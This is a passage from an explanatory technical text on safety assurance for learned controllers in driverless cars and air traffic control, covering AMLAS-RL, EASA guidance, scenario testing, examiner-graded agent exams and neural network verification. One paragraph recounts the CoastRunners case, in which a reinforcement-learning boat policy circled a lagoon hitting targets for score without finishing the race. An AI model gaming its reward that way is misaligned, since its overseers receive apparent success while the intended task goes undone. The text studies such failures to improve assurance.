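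Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learned policy acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain, so the policy also learns from its own mistakes. An assessor can check the training record for such examples. A high score on unseen recordings of the expert is weaker evidence, because the expert's driving determined every situation in them. A closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change the situation it faces next, is needed to show that the policy can recover from its mistakes.

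### Why reinforcement learning needs different evidence

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS for models that learn from examples with known right answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data as it acts, so there is no data set to inspect before training. Its choices can also leave gaps in that data. For example, a robot that learns early in training to avoid narrow passages will gain little further experience of them.

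The training reward is also a proxy for the safety requirement, and may be a poor one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, describes an agent that instructs aircraft to turn, climb or descend. Its reward favours staying near the planned route and keeping aircraft apart, and discourages excessive or back-and-forth commands. Each aim is sensible, but if the designers gave too much weight to avoiding commands, the agent might not issue an extra turn needed to keep two aircraft apart.

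*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a policy that exploited a gap between its reward and the intended task. OpenAI trained it to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the score came from hitting targets along the course. The policy found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. A count of finished races would have exposed the problem, which a graph of reward during training would have hidden.

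It is often impossible to tell whether a single action is safe. A slight left turn may be harmless at first but lead a robot into a dangerous area ten steps later. Imrie and colleagues therefore assess sequences of actions, and their requirements for the learned policy are largely the same as those for the whole vehicle.

### How AMLAS-RL replaces the data sets

AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages but replaces the three data sets of stage 3 with three plans. The training plan covers the simulator, how each practice run starts and ends, and what the developers will record. The internal test plan describes how they will test the trained component. An independent team writes the verification plan, which focuses on finding failures, and the developers do not see it.

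The four data properties now apply mainly to the simulator and how training uses it. The simulated sensor readings must resemble those of the real system (relevance), the simulated physics must be right (accuracy), and the simulator must cover the operating domain (completeness). Training must also explore widely and return to situations where the policy needs more practice (balance).

Developers write the reward in stage 4 and record it in the log. They also record outcomes such as collisions, because they do not treat a rising reward as evidence of safety. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that stages 3 and 4 may overlap, because the reward influences where the policy explores and so what data it gets.

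### The wheeled-vehicle example

Imrie and colleagues apply the method to a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach a destination while avoiding one obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones, which might damage the goods. All positions are random. The policy receives 48 range-sensor readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

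The scoping stage produces three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches its destination before running out of energy with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

The collision requirement is ambiguous. Taken literally, it could mean a one in ten chance of avoiding a collision, which would permit collisions on nine missions out of ten. In its later calculations, the team interprets it as a 10% limit on the chance of a collision in each mission. But "on any mission" could also mean a 10% chance of even one collision over the vehicle's whole working life. If that life were 100 missions, the limit for each would be about 0.1%. A vehicle that collided on 5% of missions would meet the 10% limit but have about 50 times the collision rate allowed by the stricter one.

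The vehicle receives a reward for getting closer to its destination, with intended penalties of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. One collision therefore carries the same penalty as 100 steps in unsafe zones, a ratio that is not in the requirements. The reward also omits the 20-step limit, since the penalty for the twenty-first step is the same as for the first, and it includes no explicit penalty for running out of energy. A policy could therefore increase its reward while breaking a requirement.

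After 500 training runs, the developers tested the policy and passed it to the verification team. That team ran one set of trials with random starting positions and another with the vehicle starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, then analysed the model with model-checking software.

| | Requirement | Developers' test (1,000 trials) | Random starts (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) | Model checking |
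|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | No more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle failed the success and unsafe-zone requirements when it started near the obstacle, and that the developers should return to stage 3. The developers had placed objects at random during training, so training probably included few starts that close. The developers' own 1,000 trials used the same random placement and did not reveal the problem.

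The component passed with 304 successes in 500 trials, but this does not establish that its true success rate is at least 60%. By a standard calculation, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 65%. Similarly, the 144 successes in 250 trials near the obstacle do not establish that the rate is lower there. The evidence on collisions with random starts is stronger, because the 5.4% collision rate is well below the limit.

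The unsafe-zone requirement limits each mission, but Imrie and colleagues report only averages, so their result doesn't show that every mission met it. If three quarters of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 47, the average would be 15.5, but a quarter of the missions would break the limit.

The published account also contains two errors. It assigns code 2 to a collision and code 3 to reaching the destination, but the model-checking formulas swap the codes, so as printed they require a collision on at least 60% of missions. The reward as printed subtracts a negative penalty, so the vehicle would gain reward by hitting the obstacle. The trained vehicle usually avoided the obstacle, which suggests that the software was correct, but an assessor relying on these records would have to examine the code to be sure.

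### EASA's W-shaped process

Aviation engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They break requirements into finer detail down the left side, then test the finished parts against those requirements up the right. EASA extends the V into a W for learned components, with these main steps:

1. Set requirements for the component and define its operating domain.
2. Collect and prepare the data.
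3. Choose the type of model and the training method.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the trained model.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's equipment.
7. Verify the converted model.
8. Check the data and the learning process independently.
9. Verify the component against its requirements.

At step 5, the middle peak of the W, developers have a verified model but still have to convert it to run on the aircraft. The conversion can introduce new errors. For example, less precise arithmetic might change the model's output from "climb" to "descend" when the two have nearly equal scores. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a project with the company Daedalean, therefore made it a fundamental requirement that the conversion preserve any performance guarantees.

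EASA's data requirements resemble those of AMLAS but put more emphasis on the data's history. Developers have to know where the data came from, trace every change, protect the data from corruption and show that they are still current. Developers also define an operating domain for the component, which may be narrower than the system's. If a landing aid works only in clear weather, another part of the aircraft has to handle landings in fog. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools or processes developers should use to meet its objectives.

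EASA's W-shaped learning assurance process puts data collection before training. This suits imitation learning better than reinforcement learning, in which the policy's experience does not exist until training starts. EASA's 2026 proposal, which is not binding, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, developers would have to show that training scenarios and knowledge bases, as well as data, are correct, complete and representative. Assessors could therefore examine a reinforcement learning component's training scenarios before training starts.

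Symbolic AI also needs such treatment, even though people can read its rules. EASA distinguishes it from a conventional program, in which engineers write every rule in the code. A symbolic system combines facts and rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down, and a missing fact can lead to a bad conclusion.

### What a good process cannot show

Even perfect data do not guarantee a correct policy. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes neural networks trained to reproduce the advice of simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The training data were complete tables of the correct advice for every input on a fixed grid. The networks for vertical manoeuvres gave the right advice for only 97.77% of these inputs on average, which left about 800,000 wrong answers out of 36 million. The researchers found every error by checking the whole grid, and they stored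 the correct answers for those inputs in a separate table. Developers of a driverless car cannot do the same, because they cannot list every situation on the road or the right action in each.

Training also involves chance. Paterson and colleagues point out that repeating the training produces a different model each time, so a sound process may yield both good and bad policies. An assessment therefore has to combine evidence about the process with tests of the version that will go into service.

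Training records also cannot correct a bad requirement. AMLAS assumes that earlier safety analysis has identified the right requirements. A policy trained to reproduce Uber's one-second braking delay would have been dangerous even with excellent data and complete records.

Defenders of process evidence reply that testing alone is not enough either. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10⁸ hours, testers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or roughly 34,000 years of continuous running. Regulators already rely on development records for conventional software, and EASA argues that the behaviour of a learned model cannot be separated from its data and learning process. Development records also help an assessor judge the tests, for instance by showing whether the developers had already seen the test data.

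The wheeled vehicle example partly supports this reply. The training log and the developers' results gave no reason to reject the policy. The process helped by requiring an independent team to plan tests that the developers could not see, but it took one of those tests to reveal the weakness near the obstacle.

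## Testing in simulation and before human examiners

Independent testers found the wheeled vehicle's weakness by starting it close to the obstacle. In simulation, testers can arrange thousands of difficult situations like this, including many too dangerous to stage with real vehicles or aircraft. The value of the results depends on which situations they choose and how closely the simulation matches the real world.

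### Choosing and scoring scenarios

Testers describe a scenario by its parameters. For the shuttle at the roundabout, these might include the cyclist's distance and speed, the shuttle's speed and the amount of daylight. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites a model that sorts the parameters of road scenarios into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions such as weather, and digital information.

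Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations, so testers usually run a sample. If they sample situations as often as they occur in real life, most tests will be uneventful. If a dangerous combination occurs in one situation in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Coverage measures how much of the range of scenarios the tests have reached. A simple method is to divide each parameter into bands and count the combinations of bands that contain at least one test. With six parameters and four bands each, there are 4,096 combinations, and 1,000 tests can reach at most 24% of them. Testers can set an easier target, such as covering every pair of bands from two different parameters, which leaves only 240 pairs to cover. But those tests may miss a crash that happens only when three conditions occur together. Coverage figures also leave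 out any parameter that nobody listed.

Testers also have to decide how to score each outcome. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe two current benchmarks for driverless cars. NAVSIM scores a planned path covering the next four seconds as

score = *N* × *D* × (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*P*)/12

where *N* falls to zero if the car causes a collision, *D* falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area, and *T*, *C* and *P* measure the time margin before a possible collision, comfort and progress. Each has a maximum of 1. By this formula, a car that stays where it is, safely and comfortably, scores 7/12, or 0.58.

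In Bench2Drive, the car drives 220 short simulated routes. Thenominal score for each route is the share completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Under one version of the rules, each instance of driving too slowly also multiplies the score by 0.7, so two instances multiply it by 0.49 and lower it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. Developers can use such a score to compare planners, but a safety assessor also needs the number of collisions of each kind.

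### Replayed recordings and closed-loop tests

In a replay test, also called an open-loop test, testers show the component a recorded situation and compare its planned path with what the human driver did. Unlike in a closed-loop test, the plan has no effect on what happens next.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, showed how much open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. They tested planners on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The closed-loop test had two versions. Other vehicles repeated their recorded movements in the first and reacted to the traffic around them in the second. All scores run from 0 to 100.

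| Planner | Type | Replay | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Written rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Tries 15 variants of the rule and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, with no information about other road users | 86 | 50 | 54 |
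| Recording of the human driver | None | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open received only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, yet it had the best replay score of any planner in the table. Dauner and colleagues illustrate why with one scenario. The written rule chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its replay score, but it kept the car on the road. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but once it was driving, its small errors accumulated and the car left the road.

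They also built a hybrid that adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed, but only to the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulator steers the car using only the first two seconds. The replay score rose from 42 to 84, and the closed-loop scores did not change.

The closed-loop results have limits too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which reports nuPlan's own baseline results, points out that the reacting vehicles follow a rule similar to the Intelligent Driver Model, which may unfairly favour that planner. This probably does not explain the planner's lead, because it scored almost the same against recorded traffic. PDM-Closed, however, picks its path using a formula much like the benchmark's scoring. Its score of 92, against 80 for the human recording, also does not show that it drives better than a person, because a recording cannot respond when the vehicles around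 it behave differently.

More recent replay measures predict closed-loop performance better. Wang and colleagues compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM, which replays recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive, where other vehicles react. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, did not predict closed-loop performance. If it had, the correlation would be near −1, because smaller distances are better. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven planners. Recalculating from their table gives −0.14, but with so few planners neither figure is reliably different from zero.

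The 0.90 is less reassuring about safety than it looks. Progress along the route was the best single predictor of the Bench2Drive score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with only 0.45 for avoiding collisions. One reason is that nearly all the planners avoided causing a collision in about 98% of cases or more, so their collision scores differed little. SafeDrive had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that explanation is doubtful because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these results records slow driving separately.

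Replay tests are still useful during development because they are quick and repeatable. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which replay error tracked closed-loop failures among planners of the same design, but not across designs. *Closing the Loop* (2025) extends the concern to components that predict other road users' movements, and tests them by connecting them to planners and having the planners drive. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting any claim with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reacting traffic.

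### Searching for the likeliest failures

Random closed-loop tests rarely produce a failure in a mature system, so testers can search for one instead. A search that looks only for crashes will find some that are too unlikely to be useful, such as one where an oncoming car swerves into the vehicle's lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

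Their method uses reinforcement learning, but what it trains is the opponent. A search program controls the disturbances, such as wind or other pilots' manoeuvres, while the system under test responds as usual. The program receives

- log *p* at each step, where *p* is the probability of the disturbance it chose
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not, so that near misses guide the search.

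Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total. For example, suppose one collision requires three events, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and another requires a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Their totals before the bonus are −6.9 and −9.2. The search favours the three-event collision, which is ten times as likely.

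Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied it as a compiled program, so they could not see its internal state. Instead, the search chose random seeds, which are numbers that determine every random event in the simulator. Entering the same seeds again recreates the same situation. The search builds a tree of seeds as follows:

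1. Restart the simulator from the same initial encounter.
2. At each point already in the tree, either try a new seed or reuse an earlier one.
3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Use the run's total reward to update the average for each seed chosen within the tree.
5. Save the run if it is the best so far, and repeat.

When it reuses a seed in step 2, the search picks the one with the highest value of

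*Q* + *c*√(log *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the seed's average reward, *N* is the number of visits to that point, *n* is the number of times the search has tried that seed there, and *c* is a constant. The square root is larger for seeds that the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on one kind of failure.

The search used 2,000 runs for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the encounters. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one case, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advice too late to prevent the near mid-air collision.

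Lee and colleagues chose encounters likely to go wrong and the search then made them worse, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, but it helps engineers understand how the system fails. To estimate how often it fails, other researchers ran 75 million simulated encounters, in which a version of ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 17% compared with the existing system.

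Lee and colleagues also describe a version useful for checking updates, which runs the old and new systems side by side and looks for cases where only the new one fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving and replaced the tree search with a neural network, which found failures that were more likely to occur and found them more efficiently.

### Estimating a rare crash rate with fewer tests

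Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the tests, then corrects the results for this change. Suppose a driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 10% of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then one in 100,000 trips. Ten thousand ordinary simulated trips would produce 0.1 crashes on average, too few to estimate that rate.

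Now suppose testers make a driver cut in sharply on half of the 10,000 trips. They can expect 5,000 cut-ins and about 500 crashes. Each crash counts for less, because the event behind it was 5,000 times more common than in real life. Its weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimated crash rate is

500 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00001,

which is again one in 100,000. In general, the weight is *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the probability of the scenario in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The method works only if the tests include every kind of situation that can lead to a crash. If the car also crashed when a lorry shed its load, and testers never simulated this, the estimate would be too low.

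Real traffic involves many vehicles making many choices, so it is hard to know which events to make more common. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them. Almost all the surrounding vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely to perform a hostile manoeuvre. Most moments on the road involve no danger and are no use for training the network, so the researchers removed them, which excluded 99.78% of time steps on a simulated two-lane highway.

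They then counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
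| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a real car steered and braked on an otherwise empty track while its software received data on simulated vehicles as if they were there.

To check the method on the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million ordinary simulated tests. The crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test in ordinary traffic and about 20,000 times higher in the accelerated tests. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed within the precision of the tests. But the ordinary tests produced only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a small bias, especially in the rarer types.

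The tests varied only two of the six layers, moving objects and road geometry. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in the simulation of ordinary traffic. Whether that rate matches the one on real roads depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces real traffic.

### Checking the simulator itself

A simulator that differs from the real world can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in once in 2,000 trips instead of once in 10,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and more tests would only make the wrong estimate more precise. A replayed vehicle can make the system look more dangerous, because it cannot brake for the car under test and may cause collisions that a real driver would have avoided. NuPlan also gives each planner the exact position of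 every object, so its results cannot reveal failures like the changing classifications in Tempe.

To validate a simulator, engineers give it the inputs from a real event and compare its output with what happened. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* for a simulator of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The simulator is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic service provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Aircraft of the same type can climb and descend differently, so the simulator draws their performance from statistical models fitted to past flights. An agent trained with perfectly predictable aircraft might learn their exact paths and then fail with real ones.

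For the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in that airspace, the team compared how long simulated and real descents took, using flights withheld from the model. The proportion of aircraft that had finished descending within a given time differed between the simulated and real flights by at most about 16 percentage points. Pepper and colleagues admit that such figures are hard to interpret, and no regulator has yet said how small they should be.

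In another check, the team used the simulator to predict 737-800 descents during one week in 2019. Its average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute, well below the 1,009 of a standard industry model. Still, an error of that size lasting two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, and controllers may separate aircraft by only 1,000 feet. Agents therefore need to leave a margin for such errors, and tests need to check that they do.

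### Examining agents like trainee controllers

Counting how often aircraft get too close is easy in a simulator, but controllers also have to plan ahead and keep traffic orderly. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, argue that such good practice is hard to quantify and that academic research has often tested agents on oversimplified versions of the job. Project Bluebird therefore adapted the exams NATS gives trainee controllers and called the result Machine Basic Training.

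Human trainees take a five-month course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Instructors grade them on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. The course content comes from the UK regulator's legal requirements. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors decided which parts to use for machines. They kept the first four competencies. They left out communication because agents send commands directly to the simulator, and they also left out human factors, which includes a trainee's resilience after mistakes. They simplified coordination by fixing in advance the height at which each aircraft should leave the sector.

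Developers can use the practice exercises freely, but the exam exercises are hidden from them. The exam works as follows:

1. The agent controls traffic in three exercises of 30 minutes each while an instructor watches.
2. For each exercise, the instructor writes a report and grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.
3. A certified assessor studies the reports and rates each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.
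4. The agent passes only if all four are satisfactory.

There is no numerical pass mark. A small isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may do so.

To check that its simulator reproduced the exam exercises, the team entered the commands from 46 earlier trainee runs. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, half the minimum separation, were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the three exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within these limits. The team checked the remaining aircraft individually for conflicts that the errors had created or removed.

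### Do examiners agree with one another?

The team collected 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each run independently. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings (Spearman's rho) was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers repeatedly shuffled each run's grades at random, so the instructors' agreement was not due to chance.

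Carvell and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, but at 0.59 two instructors could still rank the same runs quite differently. Kendall's W adds little independent support, because it follows almost directly from the average correlation and the number of instructors. Using written reports and a separate assessor should reduce the effect of one instructor's opinion, but the study measured agreement on the grades, not on the assessor's final decision.

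Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people. This suggests that they could apply the scale to agents, but not that a given grade predicts the same future performance for an agent as for a person.

### The two rounds in 2025

The team examined two prototypes. Hawk follows rules based on training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimiser to adjust each aircraft's planned route and height.

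| Agent and round | Rated satisfactory | Rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The January reports identified specific faults for Hawk's developers to fix. In two exercises, for example, three aircraft had failed to reach the height agreed for leaving the sector. The developers changed the rules to give these heights more priority, detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left the sector at the agreed height.

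The examiners found safety problems that an automatic count of violations would have missed. Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the permitted minimum, so it would have had a perfect score on such a count. The examiners failed it on safety because in several situations it had not ensured that the aircraft would stay apart. Controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or no further instruction follows. Hawk also kept aircraft apart, but its assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Both agents had sometimes been safe only by luck, like the shuttle that stops for the wrong reason and so avoids hitting the cyclist.

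Hawk still lacked one competency, safety, which Carvell and colleagues call the core of the job. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, which is true only of the number of competencies. They also describe just one set of three exam exercises for both rounds. If Hawk took the same exercises twice, its developers had already received detailed feedback on them, so the August result is weaker evidence of how it would handle new traffic.

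An exam result also applies only to the version of the agent that took the exam. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic industry body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon attributes this to processing power, not to the agent's method. A faster version might do better, but an agent that cannot plan in time is not ready to control traffic.

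### Can a human exam show that a machine is safe?

The case for such exams is that they apply an established standard, cover judgements that are hard to measure automatically, allow direct comparison with trainees, and let examiners explain each failure in terms developers can use. Other developers are adopting the approach. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes plans to use Machine Basic Training to assess another Bluebird agent on interpretability, among other qualities.

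The main objection is that an exam designed for people relies on abilities it does not test. An examiner who sees a trainee separate two aircraft safely can reasonably assume that the trainee understands why they must stay apart, and would still manage if one had an unfamiliar call sign or its pilot sounded confused. An agent may handle the exam traffic well and still fail after a small change that no person would find difficult. Three half-hour exercises suffice for trainees partly because examiners have long experience of how people who pass go on to perform, and they have no such experience with machines.

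Leaving out communication and human factors makes this problem worse, because those are where an examiner might notice that a candidate has misunderstood something. Even for people, passing the course leads only to more advanced training, not a licence.

The objection is stronger for learned policies than for the agents examined so far. Engineers can read Hawk's rules and inspect Falcon's plans, but a neural network has nothing comparable that explains its choices. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical learned agent that has passed the exam and is advising a controller. An instructor can ask a trainee to explain a decision, but the case study does not settle what would count as an explanation from such an agent.

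Defenders of the exam can reply that nobody proposes to rely on it alone. Pepper and colleagues argue that automated tests are insufficient without human examiners, and the two kinds of test have different weaknesses. Their simulator can run a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so in one day it could produce as much traffic as 800 exams. Testers could vary the exercises, search for failures automatically, and ask controllers to judge the most worrying cases. The search should also include radio failures and aircraft entering the airspace without permission, which the simulator does not yet cover and Pepper and colleagues leave to future work.

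According to Aerospace America, Project Bluebird also planned a trial for 2026 in which an agent would receive live information about real traffic. Such a trial can expose the agent to situations that neither the simulator's designers nor the examiners thought to include. But if human controllers continue to direct the aircraft, the agent's choices don't affect what happens next, which is also a limitation of replay tests.

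## Mathematical proof of how the component behaves

A simulator always leaves some situations untested between the encounters it runs, but neural network verification covers a whole range of situations at once. An engineer specifies a range for each input to the network and a condition that the output must meet. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in those ranges. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input for which the output breaks the condition) or no answer in the time allowed.

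### Bounding a small network by hand

Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5. A thousand trial inputs would all give acceptable outputs, but they would not rule out an output above 1.5 for an untested input.

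Interval arithmetic carries the whole range of each input through the network. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same range holds for *h*₂, so *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. It allows *h*₁ and *h*₂ to both equal 1, which is impossible because *x*₁ cannot be both larger and smaller than *x*₂.

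Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack:

- If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, then *h*₂ is zero and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
- If *x*₂ is larger, then *h*₁ is zero and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds. No tighter bound is possible, because the inputs 1 and 0 give *y* = 1.

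A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes. Halving both ranges here gives four boxes, and interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 in each. This works well with few inputs. Splitting each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle. But a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and even halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, which is too many to check.

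### Why exact proofs become expensive

Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Verifiers avoid most of the splits. If the bounds show that a unit's input is always positive, only one of its two cases is possible. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, treats the network as a set of linear equations and temporarily lets some ReLUs have the wrong output. It repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to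 settle all the others. The leading tools now use graphics processors to compute bounds quickly, split where the bounds are too loose, and repeat.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research has used ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system that advises turns for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated a score for each possible action in each situation and stored the scores in a table. The table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

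A separate network handles each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to either side. The one with the lowest score becomes the new advisory.

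Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of which appear together in the fifth row below.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In the same conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
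| If the intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is close, directly ahead and moving away more slowly, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| The network gives one particular piece of advice throughout a stated region (four properties) | 1 each | All four proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
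| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 counterexamples to the second property acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice and may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The property was too strict for those cases. The counterexample in the last row was a real error, where the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers intended to retrain the network.

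A proved property may still be weak evidence of safety. The third row covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead, with both aircraft near their top speeds. This is about one forty-millionth of all possible inputs, found by multiplying together the share of each input's range that is covered. If the aircraft are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The property also rules out only "clear of conflict", so a turn in the wrong direction would satisfy it.

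### Following an encounter from start to finish

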